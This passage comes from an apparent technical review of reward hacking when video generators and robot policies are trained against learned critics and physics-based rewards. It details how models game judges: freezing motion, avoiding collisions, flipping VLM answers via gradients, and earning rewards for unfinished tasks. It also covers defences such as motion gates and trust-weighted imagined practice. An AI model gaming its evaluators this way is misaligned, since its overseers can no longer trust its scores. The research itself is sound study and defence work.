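where $\Delta$ is the logarithm of how much more probable a clip has become since training began, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ both grow with $v$. With the published settings, a loser with the worst possible score pushes the generator about 2.2 times as hard at the start of training as one with the best possible score. A mistake by the critic can therefore change how much a pair matters, but it can't turn a bad clip into a winner.

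On VideoPhy-2, the share of clips rated at least 4 out of 5 for both physics and agreement with the prompt rose from 12.9% to 16.3%. The paper also reports a 4.5-fold increase in the score on hard actions, which with 180 hard prompts is a rise from 2 successful clips to 9. VideoPhy-2-AutoEval, the critic that produced these ratings, is the successor to the one that supplied the weights, so the two may share some biases.

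Two less closely related tests gave stronger evidence. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the share of successful clips rose from 41.2% to 55.3%. When 104 people chose which clip followed physical laws better, they picked the trained generator's clip over the original's 86.5% of the time. They also preferred the trained generator to Sora 2 in 67.3% of comparisons and to Veo 3.1 in 64.4%.

The critic's weights account for only about a fifth of the gain in the VideoPhy-2 score, which still reached 15.6% without them. The comparison between real and generated footage contributed more. On a smaller Wan model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from 12.3% to 12.8%, while PhyGDPO raised it to 14.1%.

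This comparison also allows a shortcut, because real videos differ from generated ones in texture, lighting and camera work as well as physics, and training favours all of these differences. Cai and colleagues' main tests didn't measure the amount of motion or how well the generated videos matched real recordings. Many of the winners are real videos of sports and other vigorous actions, so a drift towards still clips seems less likely here than with PhysCorr.

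### Training through a VLM's answer

DPO and GRPO use only a critic's output. If the critic is a neural network, training can also use its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the score fastest. *PhyCo* (Narayanan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this gradient to train Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2 generator to follow chosen settings for friction, bounciness, softness and applied force.

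They first trained the generator on more than 100,000 simulated clips with known settings. They also fine-tuned a small Qwen VLM to answer yes-or-no questions about such clips, for example whether the friction lies between two given values. It was right about 85% of the time. For each question about a generated clip, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\zeta_{\text{correct}}-\zeta_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $\zeta$ is the VLM's internal score for an answer. Suppose the user asked for low friction, and the VLM gives "yes, the friction is low" a score of 1 and "no" a score of 2. The loss is then 1.31. Its gradient runs back through the VLM and the denoising steps to the layers of the generator that handle the settings. This stage took only 100 updates, or about 70 minutes.

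The method is efficient, but it is also a very direct way to exploit a critic. A gradient can lead to small changes in the picture that flip the VLM's answer without changing how the object moves.

Narayanan and colleagues tested how well the generator followed the settings, using a VLM fine-tuned in the same way as the one that supplied the reward. By its estimates, the VLM stage reduced the average error in the direction of the force from 38° to 23°, and the error in bounciness from 0.28 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the generator had been trained to do well on this kind of estimate. Even on simulated clips with known settings, the VLM's estimates were off by 0.14 on average, about as much as some of the errors measured for the trained generator.

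Physics-IQ is an independent test that compares generated clips with real recordings. The original generator scored 27.7. Training on the simulations raised the score to 35.3, and the VLM stage raised it to 36.3, so the critic contributed 1 point of the 8.6-point gain.

The researchers also tried generating only 57 frames, the length used in training, and repeating the last frame to fill the 120 that the benchmark requires. The score rose to 43.6 with the VLM stage and to 38.9 without it. These clips scored higher than the ones that keep moving, even though more than half of each is frozen. Evidently, a clip that moves well and then stops can outscore one that continues badly, so a higher Physics-IQ score doesn't rule out a loss of motion.

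The VLM contributes more in this version, 4.7 points, but a separate measure of how closely the motion in a set of clips resembles real motion changed by less than 2% in every domain. The VLM stage may have corrected some details, but there is little sign that it changed the dynamics much. The paper's human comparisons can't resolve this because none of them compares clips from before and after the VLM stage.

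Li, Fang and colleagues also trained a generator to maximise the score from their WorldModelBench judge, and report that the generator's performance as a world model improved. The same judge produces the benchmark's scores, so a gain on WorldModelBench can't show whether human ratings or measurements would also improve.

### Prediction error as the reward

A prediction-error critic can reward a generator for making videos in which little happens, because they are easy to predict. In *PAVXploreRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this before they began training. Their generator is a world model for robots that takes recent frames and the robot's planned actions and produces the next 3.2 seconds of video. They retrained V-JEPA 2's predictor on robot footage to predict features from a starting frame and the actions, and rewarded the generator when the features of its clip were close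 to that prediction.

To check the reward, they scored 12 versions of each clip. These included the real recording, the generator's own output, noisy, shortened and slowed versions, and one that repeated the first frame throughout. The real recording never came first, and the researchers report that it consistently scored below the frozen version. They therefore added a penalty for stillness, and the reward became

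$$r = -d(A) + \lambda\,d(0).$$

Here $d(A)$ is the distance between the clip's features and the prediction for the robot's actual actions, and $d(0)$ is the distance to the prediction for no action. Suppose a real clip has distances of 0.40 and 0.45, while a frozen clip has 0.38 and 0.20. Without the penalty, the frozen clip ranks first because its 0.38 is smaller. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, the real clip ranks first, with a score of −0.04 against −0.22 for the frozen one. At that setting, the real recording ranked first 82% of the time.

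In a blinded comparison of 100 clips, evaluators preferred the trained generator for physical plausibility 60.5% of the time and the original 22.5%, and the rest were ties. The evaluators also saw the real recording, so they may have been judging similarity to it as much as plausibility. The error in optical flow, compared with the real recording, also fell from 0.346 to 0.306. Smaller movements alone could lower that error, but the direction of the flow also matched the recording slightly better.

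Most of the reward, though, was based on similarity to real recordings. Wang and colleagues used prediction error for only about 10% of the training samples, those in which they had altered the robot's actions and so had no matching video. For the other 90%, similarity to the recording made up nine-tenths of the reward and was mostly measured on pixels. In shorter training runs, pixel similarity alone gave a flow error of 0.333, adding the prediction-error samples gave 0.325, and the full reward gave 0.310. The human preference is therefore good evidence for the whole method but weak evidence that prediction error works as a reward.

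*PhysForce* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test because prediction error was the only reward. Its generator takes an image and an arrow representing a push or a wind. After supervised training, mostly on simulated clips, the team trained it further with 100 real videos and no arrows. V-JEPA supplies the prediction error, and a separate network estimates where the scene is changing. Errors in those regions count more, so an easily predicted background can't dominate the reward.

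The researchers also added a gate that discards clips with too little or too much motion, an unstable picture or poor image quality. They used only the remaining clips for comparison and training. The table shows what happened when they removed parts of the method. "Motion" is the average amount of motion in the affected region, in scenes unlike those in the supervised training. "Overlap" is a version of the Physics-IQ measure, for 80 other clips with a known correct outcome.

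| Version | Motion | Overlap with the correct motion |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.063 | 0.538 |
| Full method | 2.488 | 0.614 |
| Without the gate | 2.205 | 0.519 |
| Without extra weight on changing regions | 1.540 | 0.545 |
| Without the 100 real videos | 0.892 | 0.365 |

The full method increased both motion and overlap. Without the gate, the clips still moved more than before training, but the overlap fell slightly, so the extra motion wasn't more accurate. The gate alone didn't preserve motion, which fell by a quarter and by more than half in the last two rows even though the gate was active. A gate removes the stillest clips, but the reward can still favour the ones that move least among those that pass.

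The overlap and motion measures don't use V-JEPA, so they are independent of the reward. The image quality gain, from 62.4 to 64.4, is less independent because VBench supplies both the gate and the test. Training was also short, with 55 updates of 12 clips each, so the generator had little time to find weaknesses that the gate doesn't cover.

### Why freezing a clip can raise or lower the error

The PAVXploreRL result seems to contradict Hristov and colleagues, who found that repeating one frame raised V-JEPA 2's average error, but the two studies calculate the error differently. In the frozen-frame test, the frames to be predicted could influence the prediction, which made ordinary motion easier to predict. The strangeness of perfectly still video could then raise the error more than the lack of motion lowered it.

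In PAVXploreRL, the predictor must predict the next 16 frames from only the first frame and the actions. Small errors in predicting a moving arm or object add up over those frames. A predictor trained to keep its average error low will tend to make conservative predictions that probably stay fairly close to the starting scene, so a frozen clip matches them well. The standard action-conditioned V-JEPA 2 also encodes each frame separately. If the retrained version does the same, the encoder can't detect that the video is unnaturally still.

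PhysForce calculates its reward much as WMReward does, from a prediction based only on earlier frames. Xu and colleagues treat static clips as a known way to exploit this reward, so the frozen-frame test gives little reassurance about either one. Even where a complete freeze raises the error, a generator may still increase its reward by producing less motion, since the error tends to rise with motion.

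### Defences against reward hacking

The simplest defence against lost motion is a separate reward for motion, but it has to measure the amount of motion. In GraftOOD, a reward for motion quality went up while movement collapsed. Dynamic degree, one of the six rewards in the robot video model described earlier, does measure the amount, but a generator could raise it by shaking the camera or moving the wrong object.

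The gate in PhysForce gives the generator less reason to add motion, because extra motion earns no further reward once a clip is within the limits. PAVXploreRL's penalty goes further by tying motion to the robot's actions. The clip has to match what those actions should produce and differ from what would happen if the robot did nothing. In the shorter runs, removing the penalty raised the flow error from 0.310 to 0.328, which undid most of the improvement over pixel similarity alone. This defence needs a known action, so it wouldn't work for a generator that receives only a written prompt.

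Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, changed how the reward model learns. Bradley–Terry training widens the gap between good and bad clips but sets no limit on the gaps among good ones. If one good clip gets an unusually high score because of some irrelevant feature, a generator trained on that score will learn the feature. The researchers had annotators mark 250,000 clips as pass or fail, and trained the reward model on pairs of two passes as well as on pairs of a pass and a fail. For two passes whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

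$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

They trained the generator HunyuanVideo with a form of GRPO, using one reward model trained with these tied pairs and one trained without them. The two reward models were almost equally accurate, at 78.3% and 77.6%, but the results of training the generator differed more. The motion quality score from VideoAlign, a separate reward model, rose from −0.10 before training to 0.33 with the tied pairs and 0.17 without them. VBench2's score for human figures rose from 0.843 to 0.900 with the pairs and 0.869 without them. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary clips is evidently a poor guide to how much it will improve a generator.

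These tests don't show that the physics improved. The VBench2 score covers anatomy, clothing and identity, and a person who hardly moves will probably keep all three intact. Lian and colleagues also didn't measure the amount of motion, which is separate from motion quality. They did show that gains on their reward carried over to other critics. Training on their reward raised VideoAlign's motion quality score more than training directly on that score, which raised it only to 0.16.

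GRPO's reward scaling may also weaken this defence as the generator improves. When a group contains both passes and fails, tied pairs make the differences among the passes small compared with the gap between passes and fails. Once every clip passes, dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges any remaining differences, including those caused by irrelevant features.

Another defence is to use several judges. If three judges each accept 20% of faulty clips and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote accepts only about 10%. But if they all accept the same faulty clips, the vote changes nothing, and training will push towards those clips. VLMs share some weaknesses, such as a bias towards calling reversed video "forward". Selecting candidates by the combined scores of three VLMs did not consistently improve physics.

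The best result for a panel of judges comes from the animation-code study, in which human agreement with the three voting VLMs stayed at about 87% to 89% after training. Severe reward hacking would have lowered this agreement, because more outputs would have satisfied the judges but not people. Agreement could stay the same while wrong acceptances replaced wrong rejections, but this could hide only a limited amount of reward hacking. For example, if the judges accepted 90% of outputs, people disagreed with 12% of all verdicts, and every disagreement were a wrong acceptance, people would still approve of about 87% of the accepted outputs.

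This is stronger evidence against reward hacking than any video generator experiment provides, and it shows that a learned judge can remain a usable reward. But the vote may not be the main reason the judge remains usable. Code that draws a ball normally keeps the ball's shape and colour the same between frames, so there is no flicker or smearing to disguise. The model also can't adjust single pixels freely, and specific questions about a scene make it harder to score well by leaving out the event. A video generator has far more ways to raise its score without improving the physics.

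### Better dynamics, smaller motion or the critic's taste

PhysForce offers the best evidence that a learned critic can improve a video generator's dynamics. The reward was computed without the correct outcomes, yet it brought the generated motion closer to them without making the clips stiller. The improvement depended on the safeguards and on a varied set of starting scenes. Without the 100 real videos, the same kind of reward left the generator much worse than before.

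PhyGDPO, PhyCo and PAVXploreRL probably improved the dynamics too, but mainly through real or simulated footage. In PhyGDPO and PhyCo, where the critic's contribution can be separated, most of the gain appeared without the critic. These critics refined the generators more than they supplied physical knowledge.

Generators often learn to produce less motion when nothing in the training discourages it, as CoRe and GraftOOD found. Two of the reduced versions of PhysForce lost motion even with a gate in place. When scores improve mainly on a measure closely related to the reward, as with PhyCo's estimates of force and bounciness, the likeliest explanation is that the generator has learned to produce what the critic scores highly. The published tests of PhysCorr and SoliReward can't distinguish better physics from clips that are merely steadier and cleaner.

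## Video generators trained against measured physical quantities

Video generators also exploit rewards computed from physical measurements by a fixed formula, usually by making less happen in the clip. Reward hacking therefore does not come only from the errors of learned critics.

### PISA and falling objects

Li, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *PISA Experiments*, studied one of the simplest cases, an object dropped from rest. They fine-tuned the generator Open-Sora on 5,000 simulated falls, then trained it further with one of three rewards. Each reward compares the generated clip with the simulated one, using the overlap of the object's outlines, the optical flow or the estimated depth. They also filmed 361 real falls for testing.

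Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which reduced the average position error on the real falls from 0.175 to 0.076. The flow and depth rewards lowered it further, to 0.067. The rewards did not improve every measure, however. On simulated clips with unfamiliar objects, the flow reward lowered the position error from 0.028 to 0.022 but nearly halved the overlap of the outlines, from 0.129 to 0.071.

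The trained generator hadn't learned a general law of falling. When objects fell from heights or distances outside the training range, the error in landing time rose from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds. A single picture also doesn't determine the landing time, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away that has further to fall. Li and colleagues trained a version on more varied distances and generated 128 clips from each of 50 pictures. The falls they examined were consistent with some possible height and distance, but the spread of landing times was wrong for all 50 pictures.

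### NewtonRewards and frozen motion

PISA's rewards need a correct video for every training clip. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, based the main part of their reward, NewtonRewards, on a law instead. Under a constant force, an object's velocity changes by the same amount in every frame. With optical flow as the estimate of velocity $v_t$, the penalty is

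$$\|v_{t+1} - 2v_t + v_{t-1}\|^2.$$

For velocities of 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives $(3 - 4 + 1)^2 = 0$, as it should for a falling ball. It also gives zero for velocities of 0, 0 and 0, so a ball that hangs in the air scores just as well. Because the formula includes neither the strength nor the direction of gravity, a ball drifting upwards at a steady speed also gets a perfect score.

When the motion is imperfect, slowing it down raises the reward. For example, velocities of 1, 2 and 5 give a penalty of 4. Halving them reduces the penalty to 1, although the acceleration is proportionally just as uneven.

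Le and colleagues fine-tuned Open-Sora on 50,000 simulated clips of falls, throws and slides up and down ramps, then trained it with this penalty. On its own, the penalty cut the average speed by two-thirds, and in some clips the object vanished. To prevent this, they added a term they call mass conservation. It compares V-JEPA 2's features for each generated frame with those for a simulated video of the same scene, rather than measuring mass. An object that disappears changes the features, which lowers the reward.

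| Version | Average speed | Position error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning only | 0.102 | 0.110 | 3.32 |
| Constant-acceleration penalty alone | 0.034 | 0.106 | 2.53 |
| Penalty and mass term | 0.071 | 0.096 | 3.04 |

With both terms, objects followed the simulated paths more closely, but they still moved 30% more slowly than before. Some of this slowdown may be a correction, since the velocity error also fell by 6%. The version whose objects had almost stopped moving had the lowest acceleration error, probably because slow, smooth motion leaves little acceleration to get wrong. That version improved by an average of 8.1% across the paper's five measures, compared with 9.75% for the full method, so the loss of motion would not have been clear from the average alone.

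Freezing satisfied the formula less well than the full method did. The penalty alone left horizontal and vertical residuals that added up to almost twice those of the full method.

The gains were smaller on real footage. On PISA's 361 recorded falls, the full method reduced the position error by 1% and the velocity error by 2.4%. The overlap of the outlines rose by 19%, but only from 0.020 to 0.024, so the generated object still almost never covered the real one. On simulated clips with faster throws, higher drops and steeper ramps than in training, the velocity error fell by 10%, but the clips showed the same five kinds of motion as the training data.

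### PhysRVG and avoided collisions

NewtonRewards assumes a constant force, so it would penalise a correct bounce. If a ball's velocity goes from 2 to 3 and then to −3 as it hits the floor, the penalty is 49. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) wanted to train on collisions as well as falls, pendulums and rolling, so *PhysRVG* returns to comparing each generated clip with a real one.

The generator, adapted from Wan 2.2, receives the first five frames of a clip and continues it. A segmentation network, SAM 2, tracks the same object in the real and generated versions. The trajectory offset is the average distance between the object's two positions across frames, and the reward is the negative of that offset. If the object is off by 0, 10 and 20 pixels in three frames, the reward is −10.

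A frozen ball scores badly on this measure because the real ball moves away from it. But the generator learned another shortcut, favouring simple straight-line motion and avoiding collisions. This may be partly because a collision takes up only a few of the frames in the average.

Zhang and colleagues responded by giving those frames extra weight. They treat a sudden change in acceleration as a collision, then give that frame triple weight and the frame on either side double weight. In a clip with 44 generated frames and one collision, this raises the three frames' share of the total weight from about 7% to 15%.

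In the published examples, the extra weight led to proper collisions. The measured effect was tiny, with the average offset falling from 15.4 to 15.0 pixels and the overlap staying at 0.64. Counting the collision frame five times raised the offset to 16.2 pixels. These averages may not reflect an improvement in collisions, since they also give a collision little weight.

Fine-tuning alone left an offset of 46.3 pixels, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 17.3. It fell to 15.0 when the generator also trained directly on the real clip whenever its own attempts were poor. The generated videos had only slightly less movement than the original Wan model's, with a dynamic degree of 52 compared with 56. However, some objects changed colour after a collision, and in one clip an extra ball appeared. The reward depends only on the tracked object's path, so neither fault lowers it.

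More recently, *Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared more of the scene with the recording. It rewarded videos for overlapping with the real motion and for matching the distances between tracked points and the moment when those points come closest. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano was trained to rewrite its prompts and generate video at the same time. Its score on Physics-IQ Verified rose from 37.6 after fine-tuning to 48.3 after reinforcement learning. The reward includes versions of that benchmark's own measures, but the model's score from a VLM judge not used in training also rose, from 42.3 to 61.4.

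The generator trained without the prompt writer scored only 39.3, and in one example, objects on a rotating platform hardly moved. A moving reference therefore penalizes stillness but doesn't always prevent it.

### PhyMotion and difficult actions

For human movement, a physics simulator can replace a reference video. *PhyMotion* (2026) reconstructs the three-dimensional body in a clip and transfers its motion to a simulated person with mass, joints and feet. The reward is the average of three scores. The first drops when joints turn too fast or bend too far, or body parts pass through each other. The second drops when feet slide, float or sink into the ground, or the body is off balance. The third depends on the forces and effort the movement would require.

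These scores matched about 80% of people's choices between two clips, while most existing measures matched 50% to 66%. People also preferred the clips produced after training with the reward. In a ranking based on 1,487 comparisons, a small generator, Causal Forcing, gained 68 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 60% of comparisons against its earlier version. It ranked slightly above Wan 2.2 14B, which is about ten times its size.

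The trained generators also produced videos with less motion. The dynamic degree fell by 35% for Causal Forcing and 55% for a second generator, FastWan. Part of the drop was an improvement, because the share of Causal Forcing's clips that people called too fast or jittery fell from 10% to 4%. But the share they called too slow rose from 3% to 8%.

Gemini rated the requested action as fully performed in 21.5% of clips, up from 13.9%, but the paper also shows cases in which the generator suppressed the motion or replaced a challenging action with an easier one. The reward can encourage this because fast joint motion, large forces and high effort can all lower the score, and the formula doesn't measure whether the requested action took place.

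### Measured and learned rewards compared

*PhyMotion* compares its reward directly with a learned one by training the same generator under the same settings with VideoAlign's motion quality score, which comes from human preferences.

| Causal Forcing | Dynamic degree | Physical commonsense (VideoPhy) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.631 | 4.06 |
| Learned reward (VideoAlign) | 0.570 | 4.12 |
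| Measured reward (PhyMotion) | 0.411 | 4.29 |

The measured reward improved the physics score more than the learned reward did, but it also reduced movement by over three times as much. The physics score comes from a learned critic, which may favour clips with less movement. This comparison covers only one pair of rewards, but it shows that a formula can suppress motion more than a learned critic does.

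Learned critics can cover far more than a formula. If two balls pass through each other, momentum is conserved, so the clip would pass a momentum check. *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) combines such a check with a VLM that judges contact and rebound. *WorldAlign* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also combines the two kinds of reward, using a formula to check whether the background keeps a consistent three-dimensional shape and a VLM to judge whether the subject moves as intended and keeps its appearance. Holding the camera still trivially satisfies the background formula, so *WorldAlign* adds a penalty for too little camera movement.

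Formulas are more precise than VLM judges when their assumptions hold. The momentum check in *VideoGen-Agent* fails a collision if momentum changes by more than 10%, which is probably a finer distinction than a VLM judge could make. But the check measures momentum in the picture, not in the scene. A ball that rolls away from the camera appears to slow down, so a physically correct collision can fail the check.

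Most of these formulas also depend on learned networks. *GeoFlow* (Ackermann, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares the motion in a clip with the motion a camera would produce in a rigid scene. One network estimates optical flow, another supplies depth and camera position, and a third checks whether moving objects keep their appearance.

PhyMotion's body reconstruction is learned too, and it can turn a visibly distorted body into a normal one. In a test on 240 pairs of altered movements, scores from reconstructed bodies had a rank correlation of 0.87 with scores from the original movements. The test didn't include clips from a generator trained on the reward.

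Neither kind of reward has reliably improved physics outside its training. PhyMotion assumes flat ground and gave real recordings of people climbing stairs a contact score of only 0.75. Adding the stairs to the simulation raised the score to 0.90. Training on human movement barely changed scores on general prompts. A learned critic can score a clip of pouring water or melting ice without a new formula, but it can lose a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar scenes, as RoboJudge did on general video. Rewards that use recordings can also cover many phenomena, but they need a suitable recording for each training example.

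### Where reward hacking comes from

The frozen clips from NewtonRewards show that reward hacking can occur even when the critic is accurate. A motionless object has constant acceleration, so the formula scores it correctly, but the reward didn't require the object to fall. Adding a comparison with the simulated scene restored much of the motion, which a more accurate measurement of acceleration wouldn't have done. PAVXploreRL's penalty for still clips addressed a similar omission in a learned reward.

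Learned critics introduce their own errors. When Su and colleagues trained a generator against a fixed reward model without also training the generator on real video, its output began to blur around step 15, developed grid-like patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. The reward rose rapidly as this happened. Grid patterns don't make a video better, so the reward model must have scored those clips wrongly.

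Replacing a learned critic with a formula can remove errors of this second kind, except those that come from the tracker. But the generator can still violate any requirement the formula leaves out. Among the measured rewards, those with no reference video or simulation to follow led to videos that lost the most motion.

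## Robot policies trained with learned rewards and generated worlds

Video generators often raise their rewards by making less happen in a clip. A robot policy, the model that turns camera images into movements, can rarely do that because its task requires changing something, such as putting a nut on a peg or a lid on a pot. But the policy can still learn to produce a scene that the critic mistakes for a finished task, or movements that work only in a generated world.

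### The training loop and its two errors

Many current policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output short sequences of movements. They first learn by copying demonstrations and then improve through reinforcement learning. During each attempt at a task, the policy outputs a few movements, a robot or simulator carries them out, and the policy uses the new camera images to output the next few. A critic judges whether the task succeeded, and training makes the movements from successful attempts more likely.

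Practice on physical robots is slow and can damage them, so developers increasingly train policies in a learned world model, which generates the frames that should follow each movement. Researchers call this method training in imagination. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes video models that supply both the dynamics and the rewards for it. Because the policy acts on generated frames, one wrong frame affects everything after it, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that the errors compound along the paths the policy chooses.

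A failed attempt can earn a reward in two ways. Suppose a gripper closes beside a cup instead of around it. With a false reward, the video correctly shows the cup still on the table, but the critic classifies it as lifted. With false dynamics, the world model generates a cup that rises with the gripper, and the critic correctly classifies it as lifted. A more accurate success critic would fix only the false reward. Critics that assess contact, such as RoboJudge-9B and WorldPhyReward, might detect the false dynamics, but only if the generated lift looked physically implausible.

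### A rising reward and no assembled nut

In June 2026, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues isolated false rewards in an experiment reported in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. Their policy practised in a conventional simulator, which calculates the physics and records whether the task really succeeded. In the task, Assemble-Nut, a simulated arm has to pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg. The VLM Qwen3-VL-8B watched each attempt and gave a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. The reward rose during training, but the policy did not complete the task in any of five runs.

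The VLM often gave the reward too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut. On a similar task, placing a can, it accepted 26.1% of the unfinished clips taken from demonstrations. That average understates the risk because the mistakes cluster at particular moments, such as when the can is in the gripper. A policy can get the reward by learning to stop at one of those moments, which is easier than finishing the task.

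Models built for robotics make similar mistakes. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), a robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt 5 out of 5 while the monkey was still in the air, but gave only 2 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

The problem also appears across many tasks. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 40 tasks, starting from random movements, with a critic's estimate of progress as the only reward. Policies reached a success rate of at least 50% on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the critic, and on five with Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the failures with these general models were reward hacking. The critics commonly missed brief events, or gave credit when an object was only close to its goal or lined up with it. Newer versions of both models have since been released and may do better.

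The researchers' own critic, SOLE-R1, reached the same level on 24 tasks. They trained it on both failed and expert attempts, and made some of the failed ones by playing parts of real videos backwards, so that the robot appeared to undo its progress. When they trained a version only on expert attempts, reward hacking increased substantially. Such a critic has no training examples of a gripper that reaches the right place without holding anything.

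### Rewriting the critic's instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues repaired their critic without retraining it. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts with a few demonstrations, three per task in the simulations. It cuts each one off after every frame, which produces many unfinished clips and some finished ones. The critic judges them all, and a second VLM reads the current instruction and some of the mistakes and proposes a new instruction. The method keeps the new version if it increases

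$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}.$$

The search repeats this process 100 times. For the can task, the best instruction cut the share of unfinished clips the critic accepted from 26.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of finished clips accepted from 100% to 68.8%. This trade suits training, because a missed success only slows learning, while a false reward reinforces the wrong behaviour. However, the chosen instruction scores only 1.007, barely more than the 1.00 for a useless instruction that rejects every clip. The researchers therefore run the search ten times and keep the best result.

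These error rates come from the same demonstrations that the search used. The unfinished clips also show only expert attempts that haven't ended yet, so the error rate of zero wasn't measured on the failures a learning policy produces, such as dropping a can beside its target.

The new instructions still raised success rates by up to 40% on four simulated tasks, including Assemble-Nut. The researchers also trained a physical arm to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as when it was trained with a hand-written test of success.

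Some of the instructions that worked best described the scene incorrectly. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM perceived it as red next to the gripper. The search had fitted the instruction to the critic's perception, so the instruction could stop working if the lighting or camera changed.

### Successes that would not happen

False dynamics are easiest to see when the outcome of the movements is already known. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the movements of successful demonstrations, for example by weakening the grip or releasing a cup too early, and ran them on a physical arm. They then gave a world model 15 sequences that had failed on the arm. Three people judged the predicted videos without knowing which model had made each one, and by majority vote they found that eight of the 15 showed a success.

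A world model can learn this optimism from its data. If the training data contain only one course of action for each starting scene, the model can fit them perfectly while ignoring the actions. The researchers therefore trained the model further on altered movements, some that failed and some that still worked. People then judged none of its predictions for the 15 failures to be successes. *WorldGuide* (2026) also trains on failures, including those of half-trained policies, to stop predictions from reverting to success.

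A model can become less optimistic without becoming more accurate. On one group of simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues' model predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of the successes. Better predictions also did not reliably improve control. In another simulation, a model that also chose the robot's actions became more sensitive to altered movements after this training, but it opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28.

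### WoVR

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show what false dynamics do to training. In one of their examples, the world model generates a successful grasp, but the same movements fail when the robot carries them out. A policy rewarded for that attempt learns to miss. Their method tries to limit such cases:

1. The starting policy makes 1,500 attempts at a group of ten tasks in a conventional simulator. From these, a version of the video generator Wan 2.2 learns to predict frames from movements.
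2. The policy practises in the generated video. Each prediction uses the first frame of the attempt as well as the most recent ones, which keeps the scene from drifting.
3. A small image classifier decides whether a predicted frame shows a finished task, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. Some attempts start close to the point where the policy tends to fail, so the world model has fewer frames to get wrong before the decisive moment.
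5. The improved policy makes another 1,000 attempts in the conventional simulator, and the world model trains on them before practice continues.

The last step is necessary because an improving policy makes movements that weren't in the world model's training data. Before this update, success in the generated world could keep rising while success in the conventional simulator lagged behind. The gap narrowed afterwards, which suggests that the world model had caused much of it. The classifier may have contributed too, because it classifies single frames and would accept an object that jumped into place between frames.

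The main test used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Starting from policies trained to imitate one demonstration per task, WoVR raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains policies inside a world model, reached 50.9%. GRPO without a world model, using the same number of attempts in the conventional simulator, reached 44.6%.

### HaWMPO

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, kept the world model fixed and reduced the reward for suspect video. To learn what suspect video looks like, they fed recorded movements into the world model and compared its frames with what had actually happened. Three measures compared the content, the depth and the motion, and a fourth rated picture quality. Another network then learned to predict the combined error $H$, from 0 to 1, without the real frames. During training, the reward $R$ becomes

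$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the discount. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, a success with an $H$ of 0.5 earns 0.85 instead of 1.

On 50 short clips that people had labelled, the network scored a faulty clip higher than a sound one 94% of the time. Ranking the clips by picture quality alone put the faulty clip higher 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a policy developer who filtered out ugly clips would have kept many faulty ones.

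GRPO cancels the discount when only one attempt in a group appears to succeed. If one of eight attempts appears to succeed and the other seven earn nothing, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the apparent success an advantage of about 2.5 whether its reward is 1 or 0.7. The discount matters only when a group contains several apparent successes with different scores. It helps the policy to prefer a reliable success to a suspect one, but it offers no protection when the only apparent success is false.

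After 200 training steps, the discount raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% on LIBERO's spatial tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on its object tasks, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on its goal tasks. A stronger discount, with $\alpha$ at 1, raised success on the goal tasks to 66.2%.

### Deciding how much imagination to use

WoVR did better than training without a world model, but generated practice doesn't always help. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (October 2026) gave every method the same amount of practice in a conventional simulator and tested whether adding practice in a world model improved the results. On altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, policies scored 77.2% without the added practice and 73.3% with practice in a frozen world model.

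The paper's own method, MERL, updates the world model at every stage and then measures its errors by replaying recorded movements. The smaller the errors, the more of the policy update MERL allows to come from imagined attempts, and the longer it lets those attempts run. The limit on their share ranges from 5% to 95%, and the limit on their length from eight to 32 movements. Another network estimates the error in each imagined segment, and MERL uses segments with low estimates more often in training and gives them more weight. MERL reached 79.7%. The table compares the safeguards in conventional simulators, in percent.

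| Safeguard | Before reinforcement learning | Without the safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR: new attempts for the world model | 50.0 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| WoVR: starts near likely failures | 50.0 | 79.7 | 82.5 |
| HaWMPO: discounted rewards | 48.7 | 60.9 | 63.7 |
| MERL: trust estimates | 30.2 | 76.2 | 79.7 |

Each safeguard added three to five points. The first row compares equal amounts of data, so its gain came from using attempts by the improved policy instead of more attempts by the old one. The policies improved a lot even without the safeguards, so false dynamics weakened training here but didn't ruin it, unlike the false rewards in Assemble-Nut.

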